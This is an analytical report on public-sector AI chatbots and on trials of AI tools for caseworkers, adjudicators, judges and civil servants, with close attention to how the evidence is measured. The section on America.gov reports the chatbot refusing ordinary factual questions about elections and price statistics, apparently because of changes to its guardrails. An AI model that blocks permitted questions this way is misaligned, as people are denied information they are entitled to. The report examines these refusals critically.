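The satisfaction figures are much weaker evidence. GDS reports that 73% of surveyed app users found the chatbot useful and 64% were satisfied with it, but the survey in the app study had only 45 responses, so these percentages correspond to 33 and 29 people. With so few responses, the true share of users who found it useful could easily be 60% or 85%, even if those who replied were typical. GDS also states that the chatbot beats widely used consumer assistants on government questions, but gives no scores for those assistants.

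Based on the pilots, GDS decided to release the chatbot to all users of the app and to begin testing it across the website later in 2026. The release has gone ahead, and GDS's guidance page *Download the GOV.UK app* (2025, since updated) lists the chatbot as "a new experimental AI tool". The page gives no figures for use or accuracy since the release. Such figures would be useful because the general public will ask different questions from the pilot users and may be less inclined to double-check the answers.

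### America.gov

The United States launched a much broader service, America.gov, on 29 September 2026. It draws on about 29,000 government websites to answer questions in plain language, according to Stan (2026), in *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics*. The General Services Administration (GSA), which provides shared services to federal agencies, runs the site. The White House's National Design Studio built it on the models Gemini, from Google, and Grok, from Elon Musk.

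At launch, America.gov could only answer questions and link to the official pages behind each answer. The ability to apply for Medicare, the health insurance programme for older people, or renew a passport is due in 2027. President Trump signed an executive order at the launch that requires agencies to connect many of their services to the site (Robles, *White House launches AI-powered 'America.gov' digital front door*, 2026). According to Stan, the order covers online services with more than 100,000 users a year but excludes tax filing, the military and the intelligence agencies. The White House budget office has 90 days, or until late December, to tell agencies how to connect.

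The GSA's chatbot searches far more text than GOV.UK Chat does, and agencies wrote that text for many purposes, so it has more chances to find a page that is old or meant for someone else. No one has published a study of its accuracy comparable to the GDS pilots. The early evidence comes mostly from journalists who asked it questions and recorded the replies.

The largest of these tests was on health. Céline Gounder, a doctor and medical correspondent for CBS News, asked 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other subjects, and found that the chatbot got some things right and others wrong (Gounder, 2026, *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*). As a doctor, she could spot misleading answers that would look fine to most people. But she chose the questions, and a sceptical doctor's questions about vaccines are a poor sample of what the public asks, so the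 test is better for finding weaknesses than for measuring how common they are.

Health answers also show a problem with retrieval itself, because official sources may be unreliable. The site promises "simple answers only from official government sources", and its health answers cite agencies, including the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), under the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who has long criticised vaccines. In November 2025, Axios (2025) reported that the CDC had rewritten its web page on vaccines and autism. The CDC had previously said that studies showed no connection, but now said that studies hadn't ruled one out and that health authorities had ignored research supporting a link. According to a *Washington Post* report that Axios cites, nobody consulted the agency's career scientists. The health department defended the change as "gold standard, evidence-based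 science".

A chatbot that faithfully summarised the new page would mislead parents but still pass a test of whether its answers match official text. GDS measures accuracy against the standards of GOV.UK's own content, so its measure has the same limit. This approach is reasonable for a question like "When is my tax return due?", where the government's rule is the answer. For questions of science or history, someone also has to check that the source is correct.

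### Political questions and control over the instructions

On launch day, America.gov contradicted President Trump on several subjects. Asked about fraud in the 2020 election, which Trump falsely claims to have won, it replied that official sources showed no widespread fraud that changed the outcome. While he was still speaking at the launch event, it began replying that it couldn't answer "political questions", according to ABC News' *Trump touts America.gov, but government-sourced AI answers undercut many statements* (2026). It gave the same reply when asked whether Congress had impeached Trump.

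The chatbot also refused some questions about economic statistics. *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* (Legum, 2026) reports that in the morning the chatbot cited official price data to show that groceries hadn't become much cheaper since January 2025. By the afternoon it refused the question, and by the evening it was answering such questions again. *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the next day the chatbot declined to discuss past elections but still corrected a claim about record inflation.

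Users also got different answers at the same time. On the morning of 30 September, the chatbot refused to tell an Axios reporter and an editor in New Jersey who won the 2020 election, but it told a colleague in Arkansas that Joe Biden had won with 306 electoral votes to Trump's 232. The reporter was getting answers again by the time Lotz (2026) published *Trump's AI bot gives mixed answers on 2020 election, Jan. 6* that afternoon.

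Nobody outside the government knows why the refusals began. Operators give a chatbot a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives with each user's question. They can also add filters, called guardrails, that block certain questions or answers. Changing either could make a chatbot start refusing many questions within minutes. Legum wrote that the administration had made the site less useful, but the evidence for a deliberate change is indirect.

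Lotz's article gives several innocent explanations for why answers to the same question may vary. David Nesting, a former deputy chief information officer at the federal personnel office, pointed out that a borderline question may by chance be judged "too political" one time and not the next. Gemini and Grok may also treat the same question differently. The site may reuse a stored answer for up to two hours, so one user could see an old reply while another sees a new one.

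These explanations account well for the differences between users on the same morning, but less well for launch day, when the chatbot began refusing questions on elections, impeachment and grocery prices, all within hours. That pattern makes a change of settings more likely, though it doesn't show who ordered it or why. An engineer might have hurriedly tightened a filter to keep the chatbot out of party politics, then loosened it after noticing that it blocked ordinary statistics. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, told Axios that the cause could be chance, but that guardrails could also be steering answers towards what the president or his party wants.

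The uncertainty is an accountability problem. When the CDC rewrote its vaccine page, everyone who opened it saw the same text, and reporters could compare the old and new wording and ask the health department to defend the difference. The public sees no new page or revision date when an operator changes a chatbot's instructions. Reporters had to infer what had happened at America.gov from screenshots taken in different states at different hours. The GSA didn't immediately answer Axios's request for information about the guardrails, and the chatbot refused to share its instructions. The White House replied only that it would keep updating the site to provide accurate information.

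A single instruction can also affect thousands of subjects at once. An agency that wants to remove an awkward statistic from its website has to edit every page where it appears, while one line telling a chatbot to avoid political commentary can suppress it in every answer. The same line can block questions its author didn't anticipate. Someone who asks whether the government has cut her food benefit is asking about her household budget, but a filter could easily classify the question as political.

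All official chatbots need instructions, and many restrictions are sensible. GOV.UK Chat also stays within limits its operators chose. But the public should be able to find out what the limits are and when they change. Agencies could publish the instructions with a dated list of revisions, and withhold only the parts that would help someone defeat the security filters. They could also keep records of past answers and let outsiders run the same questions every day, as Full Fact does with consumer chatbots. This will matter more in 2027 if people begin to rely on the site for applications and renewals as well as information.

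### New York, Canada and Singapore

New York City's MyCity chatbot is the best-known failure. The city launched it in October 2023 to help business owners understand local rules. In March 2024 reporters at The Markup, a news site, found that its answers described illegal practices as legal, including landlords turning away tenants who pay with housing vouchers, employers taking a cut of their workers' tips, and shops refusing cash. The city added warnings and kept the chatbot online. In early 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, announced plans to shut it down to save money.

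The reporters went looking for errors, so an error rate can't be calculated from their findings. But the mistakes were serious and concerned common questions. A warning label offers limited protection against such mistakes, because shopkeepers who need the chatbot don't already know the law and have no obvious reason to suspect a confident answer.

Canada's Auditor General tested the tax agency's chatbot, Charlie, as part of an audit of its contact centres published in October 2025. The auditors asked Charlie six questions, and it answered two correctly. A result from so small a sample is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 4% to 78%. Charlie also dates from 2020, before chatbots that write new answers became common, so its score is weak evidence of how accurate current models are.

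The audit is more useful for its comparison with people. The auditors phoned the agency's contact centres and found that staff answered general questions about personal tax correctly only 17% of the time. GDS published no such figure for British helplines, and neither MÖVE nor the Amsterdam framework has one for German or Dutch officials. A chatbot's 10% failure rate is hard to judge without knowing how often staff make mistakes. It would be worse than a well-trained adviser but much better than the Canadian phone line. Many people would get no help without a chatbot, because they can't get through to an adviser or don't try.

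Singapore was testing a new chatbot for official information in August 2026, according to CNA's *Singapore government beta testing new chatbot to make official information more accessible* (2026). GovTech Singapore and the Public Service Division, the agencies responsible, stressed that it doesn't replace helplines or the officers who speak with the public. Those services matter to people like the 120 in every 1,000 whom GOV.UK Chat leaves without an answer. An office that closed its phone lines because its chatbot could handle most questions would take help away from the people the chatbot serves worst. GDS hopes that GOV.UK Chat will eventually pass users it can't answer to a department's staff within the same chat.

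### Whether anyone acted on a wrong answer

None of these tests tracked what people did next. A wrong answer harms someone only if they believe it, act on it, and nobody corrects the result in time. Roughly 90 of every 1,000 answers from GOV.UK Chat were flawed. If half of those omitted only details that didn't matter to the person asking, and half of the remaining people followed the link and noticed the problem, about 22 people would act on bad information. If the omissions usually mattered and hardly anyone followed the link, the number would be closer to 80. Both sets of assumptions are invented, and the published evidence doesn't rule out either.

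GDS came closest to measuring this in its web pilot. It gave 99 people five timed tasks each and asked 15 others to keep a diary of their use for a week. Set tasks can show whether a person reaches the right conclusion after reading an answer, which is a better measure than the accuracy of the text. But participants have no money at stake in a practice task, so they may check answers less carefully than they would if their own rent were affected, or they may check more carefully because a researcher is timing them. GDS reports that the answers helped participants decide what to do next, but not how often they decided correctly.

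Following real users would be difficult. Researchers would have to ask permission to contact them weeks later, or link their conversations to their later applications, and many people would reasonably object to a government keeping such records. Researchers might still miss the worst errors. If a chatbot wrongly tells someone that she doesn't qualify for a benefit, she may never apply, and then no office will have a file on her and no appeal or audit will find the mistake. Complaints would also undercount these cases, because she has no reason to complain about an answer she believes.

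This measurement would be more urgent if agents filled in forms or submitted applications for users, who might never see the answers the agents acted on. How answers affect actions is easier to study among staff. One randomised experiment used 770 questions about food benefits to measure how a chatbot's right and wrong suggestions changed caseworkers' answers.

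## Randomised experiments with caseworkers and officials

To measure how a chatbot's suggestion affects a caseworker's answer, researchers need to know how she would have answered without it. They can't observe this directly, because answering a question once can influence how she answers it again. Instead, they usually use a control group of similar people who do the same work over the same period without the chatbot.

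Suppose adjudicators take 15 minutes to write a questionnaire in February, receive a drafting tool in March and take 12 minutes in April. The tool may have saved the three minutes, the April claims may have been simpler, or new staff may have learned the job. A control group of adjudicators without the tool would have gone through the same changes, so if they also took 12 minutes in April, the tool probably saved no time.

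The two groups also have to be alike. If staff could choose whether to use the tool, the most enthusiastic would choose it, and they may already have been faster. Random assignment spreads speed, skill and enthusiasm roughly evenly if the groups are large enough, so researchers can attribute a difference between the groups to the tool. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) explains this reasoning but warns that such trials often take place in artificial settings and lack realism. The British government's *Guidance on the impact evaluation of AI interventions* tells evaluators to look first for a workable experimental method.

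Trials differ in how they assign people to conditions. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) defines a parallel design as one in which each person stays in one group throughout. In a crossover design, each person works under both conditions in a random order, which helps when participants are few and differ a lot. In a one-group before-and-after design, everyone does a task without AI and then with it, so there is no control group.

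### Food-benefit rules in Los Angeles

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), formerly called food stamps, helps poor American households buy food. Because nonprofit caseworkers in Los Angeles help people apply for many other programmes as well as SNAP, few are experts in its rules. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) measured how a chatbot's suggestions changed these caseworkers' answers.

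They first built a test from mistakes that state agencies had made in SNAP cases, such as leaving out income or refusing a valid deduction. They picked out common errors from 2017 to 2022 in federal quality-control records, had GPT-4 write questions about them, and asked SNAP auditors to revise the questions. At least two auditors confirmed each answer. The test has 770 multiple-choice questions on California's rules, each with four or five options. For 25 of them, the answer depends on the client's circumstances. For example, a pensioner on certain benefits can deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment, but a younger adult with no disability can't.

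The experiment used 89 of the 770 questions. Between May and July 2025, 125 caseworkers with an average of four years' experience each answered 45 of them. The researchers randomly assigned 31 caseworkers to a control group that saw only the questions. With each question, the other 94 also saw a suggestion that appeared gradually, as if a chatbot were typing it.

The team simulated the chatbot with suggestions they had generated in advance using two OpenAI models. For each question, they chose the most helpful correct suggestion and, if the models had produced any wrong ones, the most plausible of those. This let the team set the chatbot's accuracy at ten levels, from 53% (24 correct suggestions out of 45) to 100%.

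| Accuracy of the chatbot's suggestions | Caseworkers | Caseworkers' average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | 31 | 49% |
| 53–73% | 26 | 57% |
| 80–93% | 17 | 73% |
| 96–100% | 51 | 76% |

The control group scored 49%, compared with the 20–25% expected from guessing. This does not mean that these caseworkers give clients wrong advice half the time, because the questions were deliberately hard and participants reported that only about half of them resembled situations from their daily work. The researchers also asked everyone not to use Google or other outside help. In the office, a caseworker who is unsure can check the manual or ask a colleague, so a chatbot would probably improve accuracy less than it did in the experiment.

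The suggestions didn't save time. Caseworkers took a median of about 37 seconds per question with them and 38 seconds without. Real use would be slower, because the participants didn't have to type a question or rephrase it after an unhelpful reply.

### Following wrong advice and ignoring right advice

For 35 of the questions, some caseworkers saw a correct suggestion and others saw an incorrect one. The control group answered 38% of these questions correctly, compared with 73% for caseworkers who saw a correct suggestion and about 19% for those who saw an incorrect one.

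Wrong advice did the most damage on easy questions, which caseworkers could answer on their own. It cut accuracy on these by about two thirds, from 75% to less than 30%. This is worrying, and the damage is probably real, but its size is quite uncertain because only four of the 35 questions were easy and the team sorted questions by how well the control group had done on them. If a few control caseworkers happened to guess a question right, it would look easier than it was, and the drop caused by wrong advice would look bigger.

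These figures give a rough idea of how accurate a chatbot must be before it helps. Across the 35 questions, a right suggestion added about 35 percentage points and a wrong one took away about 19, so a chatbot would break even if it was right a little more than a third of the time. On easy questions, a right suggestion added only 10 points and a wrong one took away at least 45, so the chatbot would have to be right more than 80% of the time to break even. A mediocre chatbot could therefore help an office with obscure questions but do harm on routine ones.

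Caseworkers also ignored a lot of good advice. Their accuracy rose along with the chatbot's up to about 80%, then lagged behind. On hard questions, caseworkers whose chatbot was always right answered 65% correctly, compared with 22% in the control group, but they would have scored 100% by following every suggestion. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau" and regard it as a bigger problem than wrong advice, given how accurate chatbots are becoming.

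Caseworkers seem to have made both mistakes because they couldn't tell good suggestions from bad ones. Their estimates of their chatbot's accuracy barely correlated with its actual accuracy (0.04). They reported following the suggestions about 70% of the time, and the rate didn't vary significantly with the chatbot's quality. Those who were generally more inclined to agree with a chatbot tended to score higher, because even the worst chatbot did about as well on this test as an unaided caseworker.

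A single sitting of 45 questions shows little about whether caseworkers would learn with practice. Over several months in an office, a caseworker might notice that an agency had rejected an application she filled in on the chatbot's advice, but she would rarely find out that she had wrongly told a client not to apply.

Gosciak and colleagues suggest showing the exact wording of the policy beside each answer so that caseworkers can check the answer, and they are testing whether this improves accuracy. It can help only if caseworkers have the time and energy to read the policy. In the experiment, 37% of participants failed a question testing whether they were reading carefully, although they weren't significantly less accurate than the rest. Warning labels are less promising because they may also discourage people from accepting correct answers.

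### Why a gain of 21 points is also reported as 40%

Averaged over all ten levels of chatbot accuracy, the suggestions raised caseworkers' accuracy from 49% to 70.4%, a gain of 21.4 percentage points. Chen, Esposito and colleagues give the improvement as an average of 40% in *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, a summary published by Nava, the company whose chatbot inspired the experiment. The summary also covers a separate 14-week pilot.

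The two figures describe the same result. Dividing the gain of 21.4 percentage points by the starting level of 49% gives about 44%, which the summary presumably rounds down. Out of 100 questions, the average caseworker would answer 49 correctly without help and about 70 with it. Reading "40%" as 40 percentage points would wrongly suggest 89. Relative gains also depend heavily on the starting level, since the same 21 points would be a gain of only 30% for staff who began at 70%.

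The average is partly a result of the researchers assigning more than half of the participants to a nearly perfect chatbot. Nava's real chatbot got 85% of the study's multiple-choice questions right, but only 76% of a set that the team rewrote as open questions, which are closer to what a caseworker would type. In the experiment, chatbots that were 80–93% accurate raised participants' accuracy by 24 points and those that were 53–73% accurate raised it by 8, so the gain from the real chatbot in 2025 was probably between 8 and 24 points.

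### Drafting questions for unemployment claims in Colorado

The Los Angeles questions each had one right answer. Magesh and colleagues tested a more open-ended task, writing follow-up questions to claimants and employers. They used the tool that suggested topics and drafted questions for Vigil's claim.

To train the drafting model, the team needed examples of an adjudicator's instruction paired with the questions that should result. Colorado's records contained plenty of claims and questions but no instructions, because adjudicators had always written the questions themselves. The team therefore gave larger language models a claim and the questions an adjudicator had sent, and had them write an instruction that could have produced those questions. It used only questions from adjudicators whom managers had identified as among the most experienced, and had a large model tidy up the grammar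 and make the questions more specific.

The team then trained a small model on 46,000 of these examples to produce a set of questions from a claim and an instruction. It trained another copy to suggest topics. Both were versions of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The claims data had to stay on the state's systems, so the team needed an open-weight model like Llama 3, which an agency can download and run on its own computers.

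The trial used 200 past claims in which, as in Vigil's, the worker had quit. Eight adjudicators each received ten claims a week. They used the tool every other week, and whether they started with it was random. Each claim went to four adjudicators, two with the tool and two without. This should have produced 800 drafts, but one adjudicator was promoted partway through, which left 788.

The crossover design made sense because adjudicators vary so much. A parallel trial would have had only four people in each group, so one unusually quick adjudicator could have decided the result. In the crossover trial, each adjudicator's speed counted towards both sides of the comparison.

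Six senior staff and members of the department's quality team judged the drafts. They saw two at a time for the same claim, without knowing where either came from, and chose the one they would rather send. Their 1,598 comparisons also included drafts that the model wrote alone and the questionnaires that the department had originally sent.

The tool saved an average of 4 seconds per questionnaire, which could easily be chance. With only eight adjudicators, the published statistics would also fit a saving or a loss of roughly half a minute. Adjudicators finished slightly more of the simple claims very quickly, but on complex claims, editing the draft took up the time they had saved. They asked an average of 4.3 questions with the tool and 3.8 without. Across 750 comparisons, the reviewers had no clear preference between drafts written with and without the tool.

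All eight adjudicators nevertheless rated the tool as useful, and six said they would use it regularly, though only half believed it saved them time. A satisfaction survey alone would have given the department good reason to buy it.

Participants sent the model's draft unedited 22% of the time and discarded almost all of it only 1% of the time. Reviewers clearly preferred the edited drafts to those the model wrote alone, so the editing had some value even though it used up the time the drafts saved.

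### How a before-and-after comparison would have misled

Most agencies that try out a new tool compare the results with their old work. In Colorado, that comparison would have been very flattering.

| Drafts compared | Comparisons | Reviewers' preference |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone v. questionnaire sent at the time | 90 | 54% preferred the model's, 31% the old one, 14% neither |
| Trial staff without AI v. questionnaire sent at the time | 105 | 56% preferred the new one, 26% the old one |
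| Trial staff with AI v. trial staff without AI | 750 | No clear preference |
| Trial staff with AI v. model alone | 202 | Clear preference for staff with AI |

Staff in the trial who had no AI wrote questionnaires that beat the department's old ones by 56% to 26%. The model's drafts also beat the old questionnaires, even without human editing, and editing improved them further, but their margin was smaller, so the tool was not what made the new questionnaires better. If the department had given the tool to everyone and asked reviewers to compare the new questionnaires with the old, the new ones would almost certainly have won, and the department could have announced that AI had improved its fact-finding.

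Reviewers' apparent preference for the model over the old questionnaires could also be due to chance. If they had no real preference, a gap that large would still appear about one time in ten.

Magesh and colleagues offer three explanations for why staff did so well without help. The participants may have been more skilled than the average adjudicator, since the department did not choose them at random. They also had no backlog to clear and all the relevant information on one screen, which may have helped. Finally, they may have taken more care because they knew they were in a study (the Hawthorne effect). The trial can't distinguish between these explanations, and all three could be true.

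These explanations have different implications for a department considering such a tool. If the participants were unusually skilled, the tool might still help ordinary staff. If the conditions were unusually good, it might help during a backlog, and the department might also get much of the benefit by putting all the information on one screen. If people were careful only because someone was watching, the effect could fade with or without AI. Magesh and colleagues think the tool would probably improve quality when caseloads are high and many staff are new, which is plausible, but they didn't test it.

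One result suggests the tool could make decisions more consistent. Two adjudicators reported that it often helped them spot topics they would have missed. Reviewers rated the drafts these two wrote without the tool well below their colleagues' drafts, but the gap disappeared with the tool. This could matter more to claimants than a higher average, because their chances shouldn't depend on who handles their file. But the finding depends on only two people, whom the researchers grouped together after the trial based on the adjudicators' survey answers. A trial with fifty new adjudicators would be a much better test.

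### Documents and data at the Central Bank of Ireland

Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Generative AI Value in a Public Sector Context*, ran a parallel trial with 143 staff at Ireland's central bank, about 7% of its workforce. The bank also regulates insurers, so its staff read many long company reports. Participants chose between a document task and a data task. Everyone did a practice version without AI, and the researchers then randomly gave half of them a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

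In the document task, staff answered questions about an insurer's annual report on its finances and risks. Graders who didn't know who had used AI scored the answers from 0 to 4. The AI group averaged 2.21, which was 17% higher than the control group's 1.89. The AI group also finished faster, taking 33 minutes on average compared with 50 for the control group.

Part of the gain in quality may come from how the researchers worded the questions. Two questions could be answered with "yes" or "no", and in the control group, 35% of answers to one and 25% of answers to the other were little more than that. Such answers scored 0 or 1. The tool usually wrote a fuller reply, which the graders scored higher. The gain also shrinks from 0.32 points to 0.23 when adjusted for participants' backgrounds and practice scores. The time saving is larger, but participants timed themselves.

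The tool did well when the answer was in one section of the report and worse when staff had to piece it together from several places. The same weakness could have hurt Vigil, whose claim depended on connecting her statement with a log on page nine of somebody else's attachment.

In the data task, staff answered questions about a large insurance dataset. The AI group scored lower than the control group, with 32.3 points out of 40 compared with 36.5, and took about as long. The control group had the data in Excel, with summary tables included. Many of the bank's data specialists had picked this task, and 49 of the 67 participants had got full marks on the practice version. The experiment therefore compared GPT-4o with people who were already good at the job and had a reliable tool for it. About a quarter of participants dropped out of each task, which could bias the results if, for example,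 people who struggled with the tool were more likely to give up.

### Judges in Pakistan and advisers in England

*Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, July 2026) reports a much larger trial, run with Pakistan's judiciary. It randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges, about half the country's total, to three groups. The first received JudgeGPT, an assistant that retrieves Pakistani rulings and statutes, along with training on how to use it. The second received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law. The control group received only the general course.

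The training consisted of six 90-minute lectures on which tasks suited the tool and how to check its output, according to The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs*. Over 40 weeks, judges with this training sent an average of more than 200 prompts each, compared with fewer than 50 for those who had the tool and the general course. They also used it more for improving and summarising text and less for open-ended legal questions, where mistakes are harder to catch.

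Court records list resolved cases by district, not by judge, so the researchers compared districts with more of the specially trained judges to districts with fewer. A district with the median share of these judges resolved about 1,848 more cases a year than one with none, an increase of 6.3% over the average. Appeals fell slightly, which suggests that the judges weren't just rushing.

Unlike the trials in Los Angeles, Colorado and Dublin, this one measured the output of a real institution over many months. But comparing districts is less direct than comparing judges with each other. More than 200 prompts in 40 weeks is only about five a week, so a 6.3% rise in a whole district's output seems surprisingly large. The evidence on the quality of rulings is weaker still. In the comparisons The Decoder reports, a language model preferred trained judges' rulings 59% of the time, compared with 42%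 for the control group. Two lawyers checked the model's method, but language models tend to favour text like their own.

The researchers estimate that each dollar spent on JudgeGPT saved about $38.50, based on the cost of hiring enough judges to resolve the extra cases. Like many of the British estimates, this is the value of extra capacity, and no court's budget fell by that amount.

In England, the charity Citizens Advice tried a tool called Caddy, which drafts answers for its advisers. Stanford Law School describes a pilot of four to six weeks in six local offices, with a supervisor reviewing every answer. According to DSIT's *Caddy*, a short summary from Britain's technology department, a randomised trial found that 80% of the drafts needed no changes and that advisers with Caddy were 1.5 times as likely to resolve a client's problem. This result is encouraging but hard to use, because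 the summary doesn't give the number of advisers or the rates behind that ratio. Advisers could have resolved 30% of problems with Caddy and 20% without it, or 90% and 60%.

Some trials have no public results. Leigh and Wong (2024), in *Investigating the productivity impact of Generative AI in the public sector*, registered a trial in which 10 to 20 Australian public servants would each do two tasks with AI and two without. The registry entry lists no findings. A trial this small could have detected only a very large effect, but unpublished trials are still a problem because researchers may not write up disappointing results.

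### Why the results differ

The type of task explains part of the difference. In Los Angeles and in the Irish document task, the tool supplied information that people lacked or would have taken a long time to find. Colorado's adjudicators already had the claim in front of them and knew what to ask. The tool saved them typing, but typing was a small part of the work, and they still had to read the claim to judge the draft.

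The user's skill seems to matter even more, because a tool helps most when it is better at the task than the person using it. The Los Angeles caseworkers started at 49% and improved a lot. In the Irish document task, people who had scored in the bottom half on the practice version improved most. Colorado's hand-picked adjudicators gained nothing on average, apart from the two whose drafts had been weaker, and Ireland's data specialists did worse with the tool.

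Chen and colleagues conclude that the Los Angeles chatbot is particularly useful for newer staff, but in the experiment, years of experience were only weakly related to accuracy. A caseworker with ten years' experience of housing problems may know little about food benefits. An office deciding who should get a tool would do better to test people on the task than to go by seniority.

The evidence on time pressure is thinner. Colorado's adjudicators had no backlog to clear in the trial. Irish participants reported spending some of their time trying out the tool and checking its answers. Pakistan's trial courts did have a backlog, with about 1.85 million cases pending in 2024, and the tool seems to have increased output there. This fits the idea that tools help people more when they are short of time, but the Pakistani trial also differed from the other two in its tool, training and country.

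Time pressure could also make the tool more dangerous, since a backlog worsens automation bias. If Colorado's adjudicators had been too busy to edit the drafts, they would have sent questionnaires that reviewers liked less. None of these trials randomly varied how much time people had, although doing so would be inexpensive. Researchers could give half of the participants a tight deadline and count how many planted errors each group caught.

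### What better models would change

All of these experiments used models that are now old. Colorado's model was small even by 2024 standards, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o are well behind current systems. Some of the disappointing results would probably be better today. Colorado's adjudicators lost the time they had gained because they had to edit the first drafts, and a stronger model would write drafts that need less editing. Current models are also much better at combining information from different parts of a long document and at analysing data by writing and running code. The poor result in the Irish data task is therefore weak evidence about what an official could do with AI now.

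A better model wouldn't shorten the time an adjudicator takes to read a claim. If she has to understand the case before she can approve a set of questions, the job will take at least that long. Even with a better model, an agency could also mistake improvements made by its staff for the model's work. In Colorado, staff in the control group improved on the old questionnaires without any AI.

The Los Angeles results should hold up best, because Gosciak and colleagues set the accuracy of the suggestions rather than relying on any one model's performance. Their results imply that if an office replaced a chatbot that is right 80–93% of the time with one that is right at least 96% of the time, caseworkers' accuracy would rise from about 73% to 76%, so most of the chatbot's improvement would not reach clients.

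This could change if newer models give more convincing explanations, which would make people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, or if people have come to trust chatbots more since the summer of 2025. If a chatbot is right 98% of the time, more trust would help on average, but caseworkers would be less likely to notice when a client got a wrong answer.

The results also show that human review can make a model's advice worse. Los Angeles caseworkers used chatbots that were right at least 96% of the time, but their own final answers were right only 76% of the time. In Colorado, staff improved the model's drafts. The difference is probably that Colorado's adjudicators were better at the task than their small model, while the Los Angeles caseworkers were worse at it than a nearly perfect chatbot. As models improve, more offices will resemble Los Angeles. Reviewers will then improve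 answers only if they have information that the model lacks, such as what a client told them on the phone, or if they can check the answers against the rule itself.

Most of these trials measured officials' work but not its effect on the people it was for. Magesh and colleagues didn't track whether better questions led to fewer rounds of letters, quicker decisions or fewer appeals, and list this as a task for future research. By contrast, a British trial now under way will measure whether a chatbot reduces the number of people to whom councils owe a homelessness duty, which is a legal obligation to help. The chatbot, which the Centre for Homelessness Impact is testing, gives people housing advice before they reach a crisis and can draft letters to their landlord or council. The result could be hard to interpret, because good advice should prevent some people from becoming homeless but may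 also prompt others to ask for help they were entitled to all along, which would push the number up.

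## Staff pilots without a randomised comparison

Most agencies that try out a language model give it to some of their staff, wait a few months and ask them what they thought, rather than running a randomised trial. These pilots are cheap, take place in real offices and can involve far more people than the experiments in Los Angeles and Colorado did. But the agency never learns what the same staff would have done without the tool.

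The largest pilots tested Microsoft 365 Copilot, a language-model assistant that works inside Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs. It can draft an email, summarise a meeting or search the user's files. These pilots ran in 2024 and early 2025, so their findings apply to much weaker tools than agencies can buy now.

### How 26 minutes a day became "nearly 2 weeks"

The Government Digital Service (GDS)'s *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) covers the largest of these pilots. Twelve British government organisations gave Copilot to 20,000 staff from the end of September to the end of December 2024. Near the end, GDS asked users how much time Copilot saved them on an average day, with options ranging from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an ...".

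GDS received 7,115 replies. It counted each reply as the middle of the chosen range, and the top range as 60 minutes. The average was 26 minutes a day. Over about 225 working days, that comes to roughly 98 hours, or the 13 days a year that GDS reported. The UK government announced this as "nearly 2 weeks", presumably because the press office divided by seven, but 13 working days are more than two and a half working weeks.

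The bigger problem is that only about 36% of licence holders replied, and they seem to have been the keener ones. Microsoft's usage data showed that around 20% of licence holders hadn't used Copilot in the previous 30 days, whereas only 2% of those who answered the survey hadn't used it. If the people who didn't reply saved half as much time as those who did, the average saving falls to less than 18 minutes, and if they saved none, it falls to 9.

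### One department's closer look

The Department for Business and Trade (DBT) was one of the twelve, and it studied its own users in more detail. According to *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (DBT, 2025), the department gave about 70% of its 1,000 licences to volunteers and assigned the rest at random. It asked all licence holders to keep a diary for a week in November. For each task they did with Copilot, they recorded how long it took and how long they thought it would have taken without it.

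The evaluators then made a sensible correction that GDS didn't make. If someone hadn't used Copilot's output, or had only done the task because they had Copilot, the evaluators counted all the time spent as a loss. Suppose an official spends half an hour generating a picture for a newsletter that didn't need one. She might report saving an hour and a half, because drawing it by hand would have taken two hours, but the evaluators would count a loss of half an hour.

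| Task | Hours saved per task, as reported | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting documents | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Summarising research | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Transcribing or summarising meetings | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Data analysis | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Editing documents | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| Writing an email | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Presentations | 0.8 | 0 |
| Generating images | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Scheduling | 0 | −0.6 |

The department also watched 11 people do set tasks, some with Copilot and some without. A marker who didn't know who had used Copilot scored the results out of 5. Copilot users compared two reports in under 13 minutes on average, against nearly 42 for the others, and their summaries were more accurate (4 against 2.5). They made slides faster (about 11 minutes against 18) but less accurately (1.5 against 5). In Excel they were both slower and less accurate. With two or three people in each group, one unusually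 good or bad participant could have produced any of these gaps, although the poor Excel result resembles the one from Ireland's central bank.

Most users (72%) were satisfied with Copilot, but the evaluators found no robust evidence that the time savings had raised productivity. They also consulted six colleagues without Copilot, who hadn't noticed any improvement in those who had it.

### Why the two findings don't conflict

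Newspaper readers could easily conclude that one of these studies must be wrong. In fact they roughly agree about the minutes. Multiplying DBT's corrected saving for each task by the number of times people recorded that task gives about two hours a week for each diary, or 25 minutes a working day. That is almost the same as GDS's 26. (Without the correction, it would be nearly an hour.)

GDS asked how much time people felt they had saved but couldn't establish how they spent it, while DBT looked for signs that the department was getting more done. Twenty-five minutes a day, saved a few minutes at a time, can easily be used up without benefiting anyone else. Some of DBT's interviewees put the time into more strategic work, while others went to training sessions or took lunchtime walks, which may be good for the officials but don't shorten anyone's wait for a service. Some savings also create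 work for other people. If an official makes slides in half the time but gets the figures wrong, a colleague may have to spend the afternoon correcting them.

DBT's result is still weak evidence that productivity stayed the same. Productivity wasn't a main aim of the evaluation, so the department collected little data on it, and six colleagues could easily miss a modest improvement.

The reported time savings may also be too high. Microsoft's data for DBT show an average of 72 Copilot actions per licence holder over 63 working days, or little more than one a day. At that rate, each action would have to save about 23 minutes for a person to save 26 minutes a day. That is believable for summarising a long meeting but not for rewording an email.

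### Australia, and a British study with a comparison group

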